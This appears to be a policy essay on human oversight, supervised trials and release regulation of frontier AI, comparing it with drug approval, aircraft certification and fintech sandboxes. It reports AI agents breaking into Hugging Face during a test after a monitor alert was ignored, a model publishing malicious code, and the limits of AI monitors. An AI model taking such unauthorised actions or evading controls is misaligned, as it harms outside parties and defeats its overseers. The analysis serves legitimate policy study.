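The company now misses about two more harmful actions before human review, but its reviewers have time to examine each flag properly. At 15 minutes a flag, the work would still take only about 52 hours. Reviewers would stop more harm than before if the extra time raised the share of flagged harmful actions they recognise from 50% to above 63%. That seems possible, since people in Dissanayake's study who caught a hidden defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it.

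But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look minor. A rule about payments and deletions would not have covered the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before they attacked Hugging Face.

### When people are too slow

A million actions a day is about 12 a second, so the agents take about 2,000 more actions in the three minutes a reviewer spends on one flag. People who review actions afterwards may discover harm only once it is done, as happened with the malicious program that one of Anthropic's models published.

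The company could instead hold each flagged action until someone approves it. If 1% of harmless actions are flagged, an agent working through 1,000 steps would stop about ten times to wait for a person. Customers who bought the agent to save time would be tempted to turn the approvals off, and *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that some products already have a setting that lets an agent approve its own actions. A sensible compromise is to hold only the actions that nobody can undo. Even a stop button needs planning, because the designer has to decide what happens to a half-finished action when someone presses the button.

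People don't need to react quickly if they supervise beforehand. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits on their agents before a task, planned the work with them, watched during the task and reviewed it afterwards. If someone blocks an agent from the payment system before it starts, nobody has to catch a bad payment by that agent later. This is a form of containment, so the protection depends on how reliably the barrier blocks the agent.

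Companies also use AI to supervise AI, since it is fast enough to keep up and doesn't get bored. The main risk is that the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the system it watches, or favours output like its own, as *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns. In small tests with planted bugs, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the kind of bug and the family of model. AI reviews don't necessarily make human reviewers better either. In an experiment described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), they led expert programmers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. AI supervision therefore seems most useful as one of several checks, preferably using a different kind of model from the one being supervised.

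### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green (2022), who studies government technology at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help decide who gets bail. He found that the policies require people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies give a "false sense of security", because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who checks it.

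The rules also shift the blame to the reviewer. In the example above, a reviewer who works through 120 flags a day will eventually dismiss a real one. The record will show that a named person approved the harmful action, but it may not show that the company gave that person three minutes or that the previous 1,000 flags were false alarms. The seller and the agency that chose the system can both say a human made the decision.

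*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) directly supports part of this argument. In two experiments, 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human judge. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, the difference disappeared for the participants as a whole, even if the human barely looked at it. The paper calls this danger "human-washing". The experiments measured how fair a procedure seems, and didn't test whether officials adopt worse algorithms as a result.

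Green would still allow human reviewers, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, much as advocates of strict containment put it on the developer. American policymakers have mostly taken the opposite approach. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming their default safeguard for AI in government.

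### What makes supervisors better

The usual reply to Green is that supervisors fail because of how organisations treat them, and would catch more with training, enough time, authority to refuse and fewer decisions each. The evidence supports some of this.

Skill at the task seems to help. In Dissanayake's study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 20% of the time and very experienced readers 45%. But the very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, so their skill was far from complete protection.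 Kaufman and Murali, however, found no link between experience and accuracy. If Bainbridge is right, relying on AI will gradually erode whatever protection skill gives.

A course about AI isn't enough, since all 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken one. The same research group had more success with warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors ChatGPT's advice on six cases, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, the warnings showed the doctors which recommendations to check most carefully.

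Another method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but deciding first loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. It also doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since Chanda's doctors all answered first and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers.

There is less evidence about authority to refuse. Participants in these experiments could reject the AI's answer without asking a manager or delaying a customer, and many accepted wrong answers anyway. A reviewer who has to justify every refusal would probably do worse. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test but chose not to, so authority also helps only if someone recognises when to use it.

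Feedback looks more promising. After Dissanayake's participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. The effect of a single visible failure wore off quickly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came between.

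A company could use this by planting harmless test cases among the real flags, as a hospital might plant errors in draft prescriptions. In the example with 83 reviewers, 100 planted cases a day would add five hours of work to the existing 500. Each reviewer would then see at least one case that needed stopping on most days, and the company would know what share of the planted cases its reviewers miss.

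## What waiting costs and what it prevents

Checking a system thoroughly takes time, and until the checks are finished most people go without whatever it could have done for them. Suppose a product in general use would bring benefits worth *B* a year. A supervised period of *T* years keeps a fraction *f* of those benefits, since some customers may have access from the start, so the wait costs (1 − *f*) × *B* × *T*. In return, the supervisors may catch a serious fault. If the fault exists with probability *p*, they catch it with probability *d*, and it would otherwise cause harm *H*, the wait prevents *p* × *d* × *H* of harm on average. Leaving aside that people usually prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, waiting pays when

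*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *B* × *T*

If a product provides $100 million of benefits a year and a half-year trial keeps 40% of them during that time, waiting costs 0.6 × $100 million × 0.5, or $30 million. If there is a 1% chance of a serious fault and the trial would catch it 60% of the time, waiting is worthwhile when the fault would do more than $5 billion of harm, which is fifty years' worth of the product's benefits. A program that can break into a power company's computers might do that much damage, but one that summarises meetings could hardly do so.

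The table shows how much harm the fault would have to do, for other values of the two probabilities.

| Chance that a serious fault exists | Trial catches 10% of faults | Trial catches 60% | Trial catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $300 billion | $50 billion | $33 billion |
| 1% | $30 billion | $5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | $500 million | $330 million |

The largest figure is about 900 times the smallest. Two people can therefore agree on the product's benefits, the length of the trial and the size of the worst accident, and still disagree about whether to wait. Huang thinks the gravest dangers are imaginary, which puts *p* close to zero, so no plausible harm justifies much delay. Yampolskiy thinks nobody could verify that a superintelligence is safe, which puts *d* close to zero. A limited trial is then also a waste under the formula, but only because the formula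 compares waiting with immediate release. It leaves out the option Yampolskiy prefers, which is not to build the system at all.

Supporters of early release would add that *d* should include only the faults that a trial would catch and ordinary use would not. If a company would notice a fault in the first week of general release and could repair the damage, finding it earlier in a trial prevents very little.

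The most harmful faults may also be the hardest to catch, because many of them are rare. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 30,000 uses, but about a 95% chance in a trial of 300,000. A wider trial also keeps more of the benefits. If the half-year trial kept 90% of them, it would cost $5 million instead of $30 million, and at the original probabilities it would pay for itself once the possible harm exceeded about $830 million. Complete isolation would cost $50 million, and the harm would have to exceed $8.3 billion for it to pay for itself. But in a wide trial, a fault can hurt the participants, and anyone else the system can reach, while the supervisors are still looking for it.

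### Learning before an irreversible step

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the classic economic argument for delay. They considered a wilderness that developers could build on now or later but could never restore. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. According to the OECD, this extra value arises when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to gather new information.

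Publishing an open-weight model can meet all three. Suppose the model is worth 100 if it is sound, but there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous fault, in which case it does harm of 400 and nobody can recall it. Publishing today is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average, so a developer who had to decide today would publish. Now suppose that half a year of tests would reveal for certain whether the model is faulty, but the delay would reduce a sound model's value from 100 to 80. The developer would then publish only if the model were sound, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average. That is 22 more than publishing today, even though publishing today was already worthwhile on average.

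The answer changes if the developer can reverse the release. Suppose the model runs only on the developer's own computers, and the developer could withdraw it after harm of 50. Releasing it today is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is more than waiting is worth, so the developer should release it and watch it closely.

The answer also changes if the tests are poor. A developer who waits, learns nothing and publishes anyway gets 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 400 = 32, which is much worse than publishing today. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch a fault at least 45% of the time.

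Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait from the net gain from waiting instead of acting. Here the first is 72 − 32 = 40 if the tests are perfect, and the second is only 22. A government deciding whether to impose a delay needs the second figure, because the first would make the delay look almost twice as valuable as it is.

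Isolation is weakest on the third condition, the chance to learn, because closed tests can mislead, as they did with the guardrail on TORTUS. If these tests reveal little about ordinary use, *d* is low and the delay has little value, however irreversible the release would be. A second or third month of the same tests will also usually reveal less than the first, while each month of delay does about the same harm.

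Outsiders learn little from a delay if nobody explains it. In 2026, American companies withheld or withdrew some models under government pressure, including two from Anthropic that were off the market for some weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough. Officials may have learned something that they kept secret for good reasons. But other developers couldn't use it to fix their own models, so the public benefited less from the delay than it could have.

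### What approval did to medicines

Medicines have a long record of supervision before sale. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. In 1962 Congress also required proof that new drugs worked, removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over tests on people.

Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. An FDA official had already kept the drug off the American market under the old law. But doctors had received more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use, and about 20,000 patients took them, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Ten babies in the United States were born with deformities as a result. A rule about sales could not have prevented this harm, because it came from loosely supervised testing, as did the harm in the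 break-in at Hugging Face.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure whether the 1962 law was worth its cost. American companies introduced about 41 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to the years up to 1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 a year for the later period as well, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

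Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, but Peltzman concluded that consumers had wasted little money on useless drugs before the law. He reasoned that if advertising had tricked doctors into prescribing such drugs, sales should have fallen as the doctors learned better. But new drugs kept their market share over four years, both before and after the law. He estimated that the law cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

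This is the best-known evidence that supervision before sale can do more harm than good, but it has two large gaps. Peltzman's article leaves out drug safety. Seidman reports that Peltzman took up safety tentatively in a longer study and found that the law had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor blocked any extraordinary advance. Peltzman still thought society would do better to accept a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

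The other gap is that the law may not have caused the whole drop. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's method attributes to the law everything his model can't explain. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better science might have led companies to do more safety tests even without the law.

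These doubts were reasonable, but they don't overturn his result. When Grabowski and colleagues added five years of data to an earlier economist's model, the measure of exhausted research opportunities no longer explained the decline. Britain is a useful comparison because it required no formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The comparison is imperfect because American companies invented many of the drugs that Britain used. The law probably caused much of the drop, though perhaps not all.

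A more basic objection is that sales are a poor measure of whether a medicine works. A patient who recovers can't tell whether the drug was responsible, and a doctor sees too few cases to find out. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator, companies that run cheap, poor trials drive out those that run good ones. If so, steady sales before 1962 might show only that nobody had the evidence to tell whether the drugs worked. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a related case for requiring approval before AI is sold, because companies produce the evidence when they can't enter the market without it. It argues that fines work less well because rich technology companies budget for them.

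Part of the FDA's delay also had causes other than testing. Staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had the power to block heart medicines. The agency approved no new heart medicines between 1968 and 1972. Its commissioner said that Congress had never held a hearing into a failure to approve a drug, but had held too many to count into approvals.

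Queues can do just as much harm. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), which largely agrees with Peltzman, notes that in 2015 the FDA typically took 42 months to approve a generic drug, with thousands of applications pending. Time in a queue lengthens *T* without raising *d*. The paper also cites research on the 1992 reforms, under which companies paid fees and the FDA had to meet targets for its decisions. That research found that patients gained a good deal and lost very little safety. An AI regulator with too few qualified testers would have the same problem and could partly solve it with similar fees and targets.

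### Selling a drug while the trials continue

Since 1992, the FDA has also had a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company first shows that the drug improves an early sign, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It may then sell the drug, but it must run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or better. This is close to supervised adoption, and its record shows both the benefits and the weaknesses of that approach.

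*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024. The FDA had converted 54% to full approval, 13% had been withdrawn, and the rest were still undecided. Of those decided, about one in five had been withdrawn.

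But full approval doesn't always mean the drug helped. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer approvals that were at least five years old. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% had been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Meanwhile, many people take drugs that turn out not to work. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports on three cancer drugs that later lost their approval for certain uses. While those uses were approved, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of the drugs instead of the standard treatment.

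Companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could end a drug's sales. In 2022 a government inspector found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tend to complete their trials soonest, so a late trial is a warning that the drug may be less beneficial. Recruitment also gets harder once a drug is on sale, because patients can get it without joining a trial that might give them something else. Early release can therefore reduce what people learn, although its supporters expect the opposite.

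Late in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug that fails. Withdrawals had already become faster. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found that the typical time to withdrawal for cancer drugs was 9.5 years in the period up to 2013 and has been 3.2 years since. Part of this drop may only reflect how recent the later drugs are, since a drug approved in 2020 hasn't yet had time to be withdrawn after nine years. An AI developer could copy the rule about trials by starting a long-term study of a product's effects before opening it to everyone.

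The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, which a trial can test, but a general-purpose model has no list of stated uses to test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that simple drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define, nobody can estimate the chances of some harms, and some risks might spread.

Drugs and AI models also differ in whom they harm. A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, who also gets the benefit. A model can harm outsiders, such as Hugging Face, which was not taking part in OpenAI's test. Peltzman judged drugs by whether people went on buying them. That method would miss harm to outsiders, because customers may be happy with a model that harms someone else.

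### The fault that aircraft certification missed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. It is hard to say how much certification has made flying safer, because engines, pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation all improved over the same decades. But the public expects the whole system to work. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant failures of AI.

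The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. According to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), an interim report by US House committee staff, the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, since it was the 12th model derived from the original 737. The new model had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Within two years, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

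The FAA had delegated part of the certification to Boeing under a programme that Congress required. Critics told Good Morning America that this created a conflict of interest. Boeing didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety, so the software got less scrutiny and pilots didn't get important information about it. Boeing also assumed that pilots unfamiliar with the software would cope if it malfunctioned, which is the kind of human backup Bainbridge had warned about. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was also under pressure to keep up with a new Airbus model. The committee also blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight".

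Boeing and its customers bore the usual burden of certification, but *d* in the inequality was close to zero for this fault. The certificate may even have done some harm by giving airlines a reason not to look for faults themselves. AI companies run most of the tests on their own models, and they also have to keep up with rivals. Their knowledge makes them hard to replace as testers, so an outside regulator should at least decide for itself which parts of a system are critical.

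Amended certificates would be an even bigger problem for AI because versions change so quickly. Boeing took about fifty years to reach its 12th derivative of the 737. OpenAI's model for security work went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 between April and August 2026, so a six-month trial of GPT-5.4 would have ended after its replacement arrived. A regulator could repeat every test for every version, which would make the wait almost permanent, or check only what had changed, which is roughly how MCAS passed certification. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of automatic tests on each version and save the long trials for new abilities or permissions, though this would still miss a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed was new.

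Regulators were able to ground the 737 MAX in March 2019 because they knew where every aircraft was. They could not do the same with an open-weight AI model, because nobody knows where all the downloaded copies are.

### What financial sandboxes did for companies

Supervision doesn't always hold a company back. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five groups of companies in the British financial regulator's sandbox. The regulator had accepted 118 of 375 applicants. The groups entered at different times between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare companies that had just entered with others that would enter later.

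Companies that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, or roughly $700,000 each, and their chance of raising any capital increased by 50%. A comparison with similar companies that never entered gave almost the same figure. About 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating at the time of the study, compared with 60% of the similar companies.

The sandbox seems to have reassured investors and made the rules easier to follow. Its effect was larger for small and young companies, and for money from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a company. It was smaller when the chief executive had a background in financial law and so needed less help with the rules. But Cornelli and colleagues caution that entry was not random. The regulator chose which companies to admit, and some of them might have done better even without the sandbox.

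For a start-up, then, a supervised trial may partly pay for itself, and the true cost of waiting could be lower than the formula gives. The study doesn't show whether the wait prevented any harm. It measured money, survival and patents, and was too early to measure the effect on customers. A sandbox that let every bad product through could have produced the same figures if investors trusted it.

The comparison also has limits because a financial trial is easy to confine. If a payment app fails with 500 customers, the regulator knows who they are and roughly how much they can lose. An AI agent in a trial with 500 customers can reach millions of other people's computers, and if one customer copies an open-weight model, the trial has no boundary. The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* reports that Jon Truby and his co-authors, who want sandboxes for high-risk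 AI, concede that their case rests on financial examples and may need more research before it applies to AI.

### Putting figures on AI delays

People who argue about delaying AI tend to assert the size of the costs and benefits without measuring them. Altman said in September that pacing would be "well worth" its cost, but he gave no figure for the cost or the benefit. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could cost more than delaying a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy, but it doesn't measure that loss. Neither source provides an estimate good enough to use in the inequality.

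Both sides of the inequality are hard to measure. *B* counts only what the new model adds to the one people already have, which differs widely between customers. Harm that a delay prevents leaves no record. When OpenAI held back Astra in August because of its hacking ability, for example, nobody could observe what would have happened if the company had released it.

Developers could measure what applicants lose by waiting much better than they do. When a company releases a model in stages and has more qualified applicants than places, it could choose by lot who gets access first. Comparing the two groups after three months would show what the later group had lost. This would involve less guesswork than Cornelli and colleagues needed, because the companies they studied were not chosen at random. To estimate what waiting prevents, the company could publish every serious fault it found during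 the trial and have outsiders judge whether ordinary users would have found it in time. That would give a rough value for *p* × *d*. The value of *H* would remain a matter of judgement for any fault bad enough to justify a long delay, because the company would have fixed it before anyone found out what it could do.

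## Who decides when a system may be released

How much harm a serious fault could do remains a matter of judgement, so whoever makes that judgement largely decides whether a model is released. People who agree that AI needs supervision have proposed leaving the decision to the developer, a national authority or an international body. Ideally, the decision-maker would know a lot about the model, gain nothing from its release, and be able to block it.

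| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The most: it has the training records, the test results and the model itself | The least: it earns nothing from a model it holds back, and its rivals may not wait | Complete over its own models, none over anyone else's |
| A national authority | Whatever developers disclose, its own tests, and secret intelligence | Free of sales targets but open to political pressure | Strong over companies within its reach, if the law grants it |
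| An international body | Whatever governments and companies pass on | Tied to no single company or country, though powerful members may dominate it | None, unless states agree to give it some |

A developer can hold back a system, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra in August. But OpenAI's staff had also let a test continue after their own monitoring tool alerted them. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Many voters would probably agree. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 74% of Americans said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

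Governments also have their own interests in release decisions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can hold up the labs' revenue. An administration could use that power to extract concessions, including over what a model may output.

In practice, developers and national governments decide when a system may be released. No international body can currently block a release, and the body that the 420 scientists proposed in October would only set standards and record failures.

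### The voluntary scheme in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a classified threshold of hacking ability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

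A month is not long, given that Britain's AI Airlock tested medical products for about five months and its experts thought that was too short. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House cut the period from 90 days after worries about American competitiveness. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall below it.

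The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, the administration could lawfully have created one only under an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law instead. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models were available again on 1 July.

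For a while it was unclear whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Then on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Lee (2026) concludes from this, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that the policy applied to the whole industry.

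Commentators on the right and left concluded that the government had, in effect, made its approval mandatory. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary approval regime in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework that followed "voluntary" in name only. Officials reportedly finished that framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, also called the result de facto licensing. It lists basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

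Some of the secrecy is defensible, because if the NSA published exactly which hacking skills alarm it, attackers would learn what to look for. But that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for refusal or the route of appeal. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was based on evidence or a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticizes the system as arbitrary in discussing the June withdrawal, while accepting that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

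The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In December, the force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

### Who could block a release under the new bills

Three bills in Congress would give the government an explicit power to block models. The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic circulated privately. The comparison draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

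| Proposal | Who can block a release | What they would have to show | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | That the model is dangerous; there are no binding federal safety standards for it to fail | Two representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it in July. The Democrat, Lori Trahan, has revised it, and the Republican, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version |
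| MONITOR Act | The same kind of regulator, by withholding approval | Nothing: the developer can't release the model until it has approval | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous, judged against standards the government sets | A discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised changes |

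The SAFE AI Act also has an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect after 18 months. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 in about four months, so several generations of models could appear before then.

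These proposals differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that after testing, a model still has a 10% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and nobody can narrow the estimate. The expected harm is $5 billion, five times the threshold in Anthropic's draft. But a judge who has to find an imminent risk might well refuse to block a model that is 90% likely to do no such damage. Under the MONITOR Act, the same doubt could keep the model off the market, because the regulator would only have to withhold approval.

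Anthropic's threshold also requires the risk to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in fits the last two descriptions, but it apparently injured nobody, and the stolen data would be hard to value at $1 billion. To block that model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a court that the model was about to do something far worse.

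Safety advocates were angry about the draft. It would have the court decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, pointed out that nothing in the draft requires the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.

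Critics also objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let labs pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Since the federal government lacks most of these powers, Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

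Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but its head of federal affairs later admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

The company also has an understandable reason for wanting a judge involved, since the government had just taken its two best models off the market without publishing any criteria. A court is a sensible protection against arbitrary officials, and would be a better one if it had to weigh the harm on both sides and could order a short pause while it heard the evidence.

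None of these proposals is law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a deal on that draft still seemed a long way off. Any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress convenes in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

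For now, the enforceable American rules on frontier models are mostly state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three new federal bills would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some.

### China, the European Union and the talks between leaders

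Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, so China is the clearest example of the gatekeeping that worries the James Madison Institute. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

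In September 2026, China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Earlier versions listed risks and recommended measures but gave no one a new power to block a release. In November, China announced that it would speed up AI legislation and include regulatory sandboxes and transition periods. The transition periods would give companies time to adapt, but a model released during one might temporarily escape the new requirements.

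The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but imposes duties on those who develop the most capable ones. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Future of Life Institute would ban models at a hundred times that amount. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

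These duties already apply, unlike the human-oversight rules in Article 14. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. But the Commission would usually use these powers after people had started to depend on the model.

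In Europe, the developer first decides whether to release a system, and the regulator makes the final decision. In China, the regulator decides first if the system is a public service. The United States used both approaches in one summer and has not settled on either.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks. In September, according to Axios, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could be useful even between rivals. For example, if runaway agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack unless the United States had reported the accident.

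Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used in July.

The most specific commitment from the talks came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released afterward. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included this in its published account.

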